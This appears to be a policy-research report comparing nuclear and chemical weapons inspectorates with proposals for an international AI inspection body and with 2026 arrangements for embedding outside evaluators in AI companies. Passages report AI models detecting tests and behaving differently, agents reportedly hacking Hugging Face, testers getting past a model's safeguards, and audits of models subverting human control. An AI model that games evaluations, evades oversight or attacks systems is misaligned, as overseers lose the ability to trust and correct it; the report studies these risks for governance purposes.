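The opposite error occurs when governments impose intrusive inspections on countries they distrust. Suppose these inspections halve cheating among suspected states, from 40 to 20 per cent, while trusted states under routine inspection cheat 2 per cent of the time. Cheating is then ten times as common under intrusive inspections, even though they reduced it. The Security Council imposed an exceptionally broad inspection mandate on Iraq because it already had reason to distrust the country.

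A better comparison would use a change in inspection terms unrelated to the behaviour of the countries affected. The IAEA Board's 2005 decision on small quantities protocols comes fairly close, because it changed the terms for all new protocols from a fixed date. But most countries with these protocols have almost nothing to inspect, so even a large change in access would have produced few discoveries.

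### Where the numbers and the cases agree

Lall found that written rules are a poor guide to performance, which fits the case of the IAEA, since it neglected authority it already had before 1991. UNSCOM fits less well. Its dependence on a few governments damaged its credibility more than its effectiveness, and an overall performance rating would hide that difference.

The cases also support Liu's view that leading states shape what an organisation does. Negotiations on a biological inspectorate collapsed after the United States rejected the draft. Staff initiative explains only some of the growth in inspectors' mandates. The IAEA's secretariat developed the state-level concept itself, although Russia, which is not the Agency's leading state by Liu's measure, helped force it to explain and refine the method. The OPCW's power to name attackers, by contrast, came from a formal vote.

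Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate is consistent with the evidence that inspections discouraged Iraq from restarting banned work in the 1990s. In both cases, the inspectors' influence is hard to separate from that of sanctions and military threats.

Neither the treaty scores nor the performance ratings measure whether an accused state's allies accept a damaging report. The disputes over Syria and Iran remain better evidence on that question, even though there are few of them.

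## Proposals for an AI inspection body

Studies of existing organisations provide little evidence about AI, because states have not created a worldwide inspectorate for it. Several public and private bodies already test AI models, but plans for an agency that could inspect countries are still design studies. They show what engineers could build and what a treaty might contain, but not whether governments would accept such an agency.

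Most of these plans borrow from the IAEA. Röhrlich recounts that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the Agency's creation was a precedent for regulating technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many uses of the comparison do not depend on the two technologies being closely alike. Some writers borrow concepts such as deterrence, while others treat the Baruch Plan as a warning or as evidence that governments once took radical ideas seriously. Copying the IAEA requires a closer similarity, because it works only if inspectors can do for AI what they do for uranium.

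### What an AI agency would inspect

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country's regulator would license AI companies, large data centres and big training runs. (A training run is the computation that creates an AI model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes.) The organisation's staff would judge whether the country's laws met minimum standards and whether its regulator could enforce them, much as the FATF rates countries on their controls against money laundering. Companies would show their secrets only to their own government. The plan leaves out military AI, where Trager, Harack and colleagues expect slower progress.

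In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would develop in five stages. National institutes would first test new models, then pool their methods and agree on common safeguards at international summits. The agency would later check that companies kept to the safeguards, and finally try out audits of data centres. Belfield points out that the IAEA had no model agreement on comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. Starting small makes the plan easier to adopt, but governments could stop before any inspections took place.

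The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival, has proposed the broadest mandate. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to prevent the creation of AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

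Under this draft, anyone who broke the limits without permission would count as trying to build superintelligence, whatever they said they were doing. The American consultants of 1946 took the same approach when they proposed barring governments from running dangerous nuclear plants. Inspectors don't have to prove intent under such a rule, but people with harmless aims who break the limits also count as violators.

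In June 2026 Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, another team from the Uppsala arms control event, published a plan for a new inspectorate. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* proposes modeling the inspectorate's institutions on the OPCW and its monitoring network on the CTBTO's. The paper sets aside whether the United States and China would ever agree to a treaty and considers only what inspections a treaty would need.

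| Dimension | Certification of countries | Staged agency | Superintelligence treaty | Uppsala inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | National regulation of advanced civilian AI | Advanced models and the largest data centres | Large training runs, AI chips and some research | AI activities that a future treaty covers |
| Access | Through national regulators; companies only if their state asks | Remote monitoring, later audits | Continuous presence at all but small clusters of chips | Remote monitoring, with visits to follow up |
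| Information | Regulators' records, possibly a chip register | Company documents, safety tests, remote checks on chips | Chip tracking, interviews, whistleblowers, intelligence | Power use, chip exports, cloud computing data |
| Judgements | Whether a country meets the standards | Whether companies and states keep to safeguards | Whether training and research are allowed | Whether an anomaly needs a visit |
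| Consequences | Loss of trade in AI goods and chips | Loss of access to the newest chips | Sanctions, then action to disrupt a project | An automatic inspection |

### How inspectors would find out

An AI inspectorate, like the IAEA, would have to establish whether a country's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task in this way. Inspectors would check that declared computing was what its owner said it was, and would look for undeclared work in known data centres and for hidden data centres. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

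One proposal has six layers of verification, three technical and three human. Security features inside a chip could record what it computes. Devices on the cables between chips could intercept the data passing through. Sensors could measure electricity use, which inspectors would compare with what the declared work should need. The human layers are whistleblowers, national intelligence and interviews with staff. If fully developed, each layer could detect violations by itself, so a cheating government would have to defeat all six.

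The human layers could start soonest, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or practised at lying those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need purpose-built monitoring hardware and a data centre that rival governments had jointly checked. Detailed rules on AI inside weapons would be much harder to verify, because armies would resist inspection. These are expert judgements about equipment that mostly does not exist yet, so they are weaker evidence than a trial would be.

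An AI inspection body could use some nuclear inspection methods without new equipment. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) assesses 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, discusses three in detail, and rates a database of public information as the most feasible for AI. The IAEA's version gathers news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Independent researchers could build one for AI without asking any government or company.

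Krawec gave a medium rating to voluntary reports by AI companies, which already publish some information about their models. She gave a low rating to compulsory lists of the hardware in each data centre, because only an agency with legal powers could demand them. Yet nuclear accounting is based on such lists. The tool that is easiest to copy gives inspectors no access, so early progress with it would be little evidence that states would accept a real inspectorate.

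### Who could start an inspection

The OPCW's members have never used their right to demand a challenge inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute this to states' reluctance to accuse one another, especially when the accused state has a powerful ally. In their plan for AI inspections, an unusual pattern of computing would trigger an inspection automatically.

If unusual patterns triggered inspections, no one would have to make an accusation, but governments would still argue over how unusual a pattern had to be. A low threshold would produce many false alarms. If the network watched 500 data centres and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them each month, inspectors would have 60 false alarms a year to investigate. A trigger also would not get inspectors into a site if the government refused them access, as North Korea did in 1993.

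The superintelligence treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues takes nearly the opposite approach. An Executive Council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would approve challenge inspections by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. The treaty partly compensates by protecting each side's own intelligence gathering, which might be enough for two rivals with large intelligence services. All other countries would face inspections that they could neither order nor veto. Many states already resent a similar but less exclusive arrangement in the Security Council.

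### Trade restrictions and smaller states

Trager and colleagues would enforce their standards through trade. Certified countries would refuse goods whose production involved AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. Countries might have to write these restrictions into law to become certified themselves. Punishing a violator normally requires governments to organise, but under this system it would happen unless they organised to prevent it. Trager and colleagues concede that the system could unravel if a few large markets left.

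Proponents of an AI inspection body expect smaller states to benefit. A country without its own experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, which would cost less than creating a regulator. The governing board would include countries with no advanced AI industry. Both features address real complaints about the Financial Action Task Force (FATF).

The trade rule could also hurt countries that had met every standard. A small manufacturer in such a country could lose foreign customers if it designed its products with a cheap AI model from an uncertified country. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which model a designer had used. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and suggest that export controls would have to evolve.

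The proposal cites two trends as evidence that such systems work. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold, and the share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. But aircraft became safer for many reasons, and governments can comply with many FATF recommendations on paper without enforcing them. Trade pressure might likewise produce AI laws that governments don't enforce.

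Belfield's version is narrower and easier to police. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met the agency's safeguards could buy large quantities of the newest AI chips. Buyers could not rely on stockpiles, because each generation of chips is soon out of date. The agreement would need active support from only a few producers, namely the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

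That makes the scheme practical, but importers might resent it for the same reason. Belfield accepts that critics could see in it the same unfair division as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might object. He thinks China would probably stay outside the agency, at least at first. Such an agreement could limit what many smaller states can build even if they do not consider its rules legitimate. It would have leverage only while buyers had no other source of comparable chips.

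### Benefits in return for inspection

An agency could also attract members by offering them benefits. *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?* (Law and Ho, 2023) examines what AI governance could learn from the IAEA, which both promotes and controls nuclear technology. According to Hatz, the paper stresses how hard it is to monitor software that spreads easily and changes fast, and it rejects copying any one institution directly. The appeal of a dual mandate is mainly political. IAEA members have tied funding for inspections to funding for assistance, and an AI agency could likewise offer computing power and training to countries that accepted its rules. Belfield's proposed agency would both promote and control AI.

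AI is harder to share safely than most nuclear applications. The IAEA can help a hospital with radiotherapy without teaching anyone to enrich uranium, whereas a general AI model that helps a medical researcher might also help someone design a pathogen. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) warns that this risk could keep an international project from distributing its systems widely. An agency might avoid this problem by offering supervised use of a model instead of a copy, or by paying for single-purpose tools.

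Law and Ho cite Brown and Kaplow's study, which links some IAEA assistance to the pursuit of nuclear weapons. For AI, a conflict of interest seems the more serious risk, because staff who had just given a model to 50 governments would be reluctant to report that it was unsafe. Trager and colleagues allow for a separate organisation to share the benefits of AI, which would reduce this conflict but also weaken the bargain in which states accept inspection in return for assistance.

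### Counting computers or judging models

An inspectorate could verify only large computing clusters and declared training runs, or it could also judge whether the resulting models were safe. For example, a company might own 20,000 H100 chips, which Nvidia makes for AI, and declare that it had spent 90 days training one model. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, the chips would have performed about 6 × 10²⁵ operations over the 90 days.

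A computing inspectorate would count a company's chips and estimate how much computation they had done in total. It would rerun samples of the declared training to check that the company had described it truthfully, then subtract the declared computation from the total. If the estimate of the total were uncertain by 5 per cent, about 3 × 10²⁴ operations could go unnoticed, three times the largest training run that the superintelligence treaty would permit. The IAEA has a similar difficulty with "material unaccounted for", since a small percentage error at a large plant can amount to a lot of plutonium. Inspectors would therefore also need whistleblowers or monitoring devices.

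These inspections would expose where the chips were, how many there were and when they were in use. In a crisis, the location of a country's most important data centres could help an enemy choose targets. Devices on the cables could reveal the model unless they analysed the data on site and released only the result. A clean report would mean that inspectors had found no large unexplained computation in the places they covered. It would provide no evidence about hidden data centres unless the agency also tracked chips from the factory, and it would not show whether the declared model was dangerous.

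A safety inspectorate would do all this and then test the model. Its staff might test whether the model could break into a computer network, evade human control or help a novice make a biological weapon. They would need extensive access to the model and perhaps to its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without having trained it. The test results would also be sensitive, because they would show criminals and rival governments what the model could do.

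A clean report from this body would mean that the version of the model inspected had passed certain tests. The company could later retrain the model, remove a safeguard or connect it to new tools. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect testing and change their behaviour, and that even full access to the weights and training records does not solve this. Inspectors could therefore clear a dangerous model even if the company was honest with them. Nuclear inspectors face many kinds of deception, but not this one, because uranium does not behave differently when it is measured.

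Adverse reports would also be easier to dispute, because the United States and China might accept every test score and still disagree about how much risk was too much. The computing inspectorate would avoid that argument, but if it found a large secret training run, the accused government's allies might still reject its figures, as Syria's allies rejected the OPCW's work at Douma.

As a compromise, inspectors could confirm which model a company had tested and what the results were, and governments could decide what the results meant. Baker and colleagues divide the problem in much the same way. They warn that a model can satisfy a technical rule without being safe, because the rule's writers may have chosen the wrong one. If a data centre that all sides trusted ran the tests and disclosed only whether the model had passed, inspectors would learn little that was militarily or commercially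 useful. This is close to the condition under which Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that rivals can always make a deal. But governments would first have to agree on the tests, and nobody knows whether they could.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, reject the IAEA as a model because AI and nuclear technology are so different. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* adds that AI is a general-purpose technology. On this view, the nuclear comparison raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models and puts too much emphasis on weapons and too little on economic benefits.

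Belfield replies that although a trained model may be intangible, training one takes large buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips from very few suppliers. One to three companies control many steps in the production of AI chips, whereas between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods on the main nuclear export-control list. This is a good answer for the largest training runs.

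Once a model exists, an inventory cannot reveal that someone has copied its weights, because the original is still there, whereas it can reveal a theft of uranium because the stock shrinks. Hatz notes that even researchers who favour controls on chips accept that the release of a trained model has no direct nuclear parallel, and that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

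The amount of computing used to train an AI model is an unstable measure of the model's danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Their treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. A cluster of 16 running at full speed would need about two years to train a model using 10²⁴ operations. After three more years of progress at the estimated rate, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 27 days.

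Scher and colleagues want to restrict research largely for this reason. Inspectors would then have to monitor machines and also watch scientists and interview them about their work. The consultants of 1946 hoped to avoid this kind of prying. Scher and colleagues think the restrictions could be narrow, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They acknowledge that a government could abuse powers to track researchers, but think uncontrolled superintelligence would concentrate power far more.

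An AI inspection body would need to revise its rules often. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the OPCW's procedures from 1997 still largely work. The IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's nuclear programme to produce the Additional Protocol. Trager and colleagues suggest that a private or partly private standards body could revise its rules faster than a treaty organisation. Smaller states would then have to keep up with rule changes without approving each one, so it would matter more who writes the rules.

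An agency would also struggle to hire people who understand the latest models. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. Borrowing staff from the companies would be cheaper, but borrowed experts can damage an inspectorate's reputation, as they did at UNSCOM.

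Chemical and AI inspection differ less than is commonly claimed, because inspectors have had to judge the purpose of civilian technology before, as they did with chlorine in Syria and with Iraq's biological weapons plant at Al Hakam. The Uppsala paper contrasts the two on the grounds that sarin has no civilian use, so chemical inspectors can check whether a substance is present instead of judging whether a capability is dangerous.

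### What an inspectorate could not enforce

*Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, which Brundage wrote while Iran was being bombed, supports the idea of such an agency but argues that it would not prevent crises by itself. Brundage, who also worked on the six-layer study, considers access and credibility the key ingredients and thinks the IAEA arguably had both. That assessment is generous, since Iran had withdrawn much of the Agency's access and strongly disputed its findings. But the main point holds, because even accurate inspections could not make governments agree on what to do.

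Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment more easily than they could tell whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb. AI inspectors might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the largest thousand, or fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon, to give diplomats time to respond. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours or minutes, though he stresses that nobody knows. If he is right, a governing body that debates a referral for 15 months would act too late in an emergency. He suggests that AI systems might eventually do some of the auditing.

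*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) draws on the record of the IAEA and the OPCW. It finds that their inspectors provided valuable information, but that enforcement depended on the major powers. When the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine in 2024, no official OPCW investigation followed. Wasil therefore thinks an AI agreement should aim to allow time for safety research, perhaps a few decades, and should not count on lasting forever.

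These lessons about power concern governments rather than nuclear technology, so they transfer well to AI and may apply even more strongly there. Trager and colleagues note that the IAEA is easier to govern because the nuclear powers share an interest in keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons, whereas the major powers' interests in AI regulation diverge more. An AI inspectorate would have to start with the United States and China, which lead in AI and hold vetoes in the Security Council. No international body has yet carried out intrusive inspections of its most powerful members against their will.

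AI inspectors, like nuclear inspectors, would need to look for undeclared activity and combine several sources of information, because any government that wants to cheat will try to hide things. Other ideas borrowed from nuclear inspection rest on little more than analogy. Nobody has shown that withholding chips would restrain a country as withholding uranium might, or that poorer states would accept AI inspections in return for computing power. Those who hope an agency could start small and grow, as the IAEA did, are assuming that AI will develop slowly enough to give governments time.

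## AI evaluators and panels already at work

As of December 2026, no international body has the right to inspect an AI developer. A UN panel reviews published research, and government institutes test models that companies choose to share. A few private evaluators now work inside the companies. Their mandates differ most in the access they allow and what evaluators may publish.

### The UN scientific panel

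In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325. The panel's 40 members synthesise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects in an annual report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They do not test models and have no right to see company documents. The resolution excludes military uses of AI from their remit. It scheduled their first report for July 2026, when governments were to discuss it in Geneva at a new UN meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

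The Secretary-General proposes members after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality. Americans and Chinese together can therefore hold at most four of the 40 seats, although companies in those two countries build most of the leading models.

The UN's AI panel has about as little access and power to impose consequences as an international body can have, but the United States still opposed it. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's first members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Limiting the panel's powers did not win over the country with the most advanced AI industry. Other governments' support is only weak evidence that such limits win acceptance,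 because the panel requires almost nothing of them.

### Government institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It relies on companies to give it access voluntarily. In May 2024 it published test results for five models under the names of colours, so readers could not tell which company had made which model.

By that November the institute was now naming the model it tested, an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in its first joint evaluation with its American counterpart, as reported in FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. The model completed 90 per cent of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks and 36 per cent of the apprentice-level ones. Testers who tried to get around its safeguards also obtained "answers that should have been prevented". Anthropic had released the model about four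 weeks before the results were published, and neither institute had the legal power to stop the release.

The institutes published an unflattering result about a company that had co-operated with them, which supports the case for voluntary testing. But a company that expects a worse result can decline to take part.

### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* by METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions.

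Pressure for closer scrutiny grew that summer, after OpenAI's agents hacked the technology company Hugging Face. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the evaluators "employee-like access". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation.

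The companies then bargained over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the Indian Express article that carried the Reuters report, says the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

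On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the reported terms for METR at Anthropic (CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*) and Apollo at OpenAI (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

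| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models subverting human control |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Agreed models, data and periods |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
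| Conversations | Staff encouraged to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved; it must be told of others |
| Publication | No company veto; redactions in narrow categories | Independent conclusions; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence and request delays |
| Response to redactions | METR can challenge them publicly | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. One large difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners. Anthropic gives newer partners less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, examines narrow questions and needs permission to publish.

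The strictest limits on Apollo apply to its conversations with OpenAI's staff. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise.

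Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These terms may be reasonable for a pilot, but they give assessors less access than employees have.

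Apollo's narrow subject should make it easier for readers to see what a clean report covers than if Apollo had been asked whether OpenAI was safe. The claims it will examine include that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control and that models have not tried to subvert it during internal use. Apollo has also promised to list the questions it could not assess.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes different tasks for the other three organisations. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and METR will study alignment and monitoring in a large training run. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, which makes it more of a consultant than an inspector.

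### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR published two reports on Anthropic on 5 November 2026. The work began before the October arrangement and was separate from it, and its terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information.

METR spent about 11 weeks analysing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speed-up to help from AI, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and found that the public version understated the acceleration.

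In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A panel limited to published research would have had to rely on the public report, so METR's review is good evidence of what access can add.

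Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made the work harder to check. He said publishing the details would reveal commercial secrets and risk showing other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

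His explanation is plausible, but it leaves the public with the conclusions but not the evidence, as when a government shares only its intelligence conclusions with an ally. In the spring pilot, by contrast, METR reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from any exceptions it noted. The change of subject probably explains much of the difference, because evidence of why AI research is speeding up can also help a competitor speed up its own.

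### Dependence on the companies

Critics doubt that evaluators can be independent of companies that choose them and control their access. Funding from those companies can add to the problem. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR is funded by donations and takes no fees, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also relies on for its research and engineering.

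METR's November reports are the best reply to this criticism. METR publicly contradicted part of Anthropic's account while the company was preparing to go public, and Anthropic let the conclusions stand. But this was a fairly mild test, because investors might welcome news that a company is progressing quickly. A finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to sell would strain the relationship more.

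International inspectors, like AI evaluators, need the inspected party to let them in. But the IAEA is in a stronger position than AI evaluators, because a government with a safeguards agreement cannot replace the Agency with another inspectorate when it dislikes a report.

### Inspection powers in American bills

Three bills proposed in the US Congress would give evaluators legal backing, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

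The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would grant the broadest inspection powers. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit how quickly a company's models could improve. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

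The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would both leave testing to independent organisations, and the latter would set no binding federal safety standards. Under the version of FRONTIER introduced in July, a Commerce official would have licensed the assessors, and the Commerce Secretary could have suspended development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

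Government evaluators would depend least on the companies. Licensing would set a minimum standard for private evaluators, but companies that could still choose among them might favour the most lenient.

### Two countries reluctant to admit outsiders

The United States and China, where most frontier AI development takes place, are reluctant to let outsiders examine it, and national laws would not solve this problem. An American inspector's report on an American company might reassure Congress, but the Chinese government would have little reason to believe it. The six companies that signed the White House agreement and the four in METR's pilot are all American.

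Concentration also makes a first agreement easier, since it would need only two governments and a few companies. American companies have already let a British government institute test their models, although Britain is a close ally and the tests were voluntary. Outsiders can also test a model without permission if its developer publishes the weights, as CAISI did in 2025 with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But published weights do not show what unreleased models can do or how a company uses them internally, and METR and Apollo needed access to study those subjects.

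### Lessons for an international mandate

Outside evaluators showed in 2026 that they can study unreleased models and confidential data and then publish conclusions that differ from the company's. Companies seem to find it easier to let evaluators see evidence than to let them publish it. An international inspectorate would probably face the same difficulty, so its founders would need to settle the rules on redaction before the first dispute.

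This experience provides much less evidence about whether governments would accept such a body. The companies agreed to these arrangements under political pressure but had no legal duty to do so, and they chose evaluators they were willing to work with. A developer with more to hide might have refused. The embedded teams have also worked for at most a few weeks, and nobody has checked their conclusions against captured files or a later confession, as investigators did in Iraq.

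Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature. She says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might undermine human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. She wants the evidence to be public so that others can help develop standards. Rival governments would need such standards even more than a company and its chosen evaluator do, because they would be less willing to trust an inspector's judgement.

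The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Many of those auditors will have to start work before anyone has agreed on what an audit should establish.
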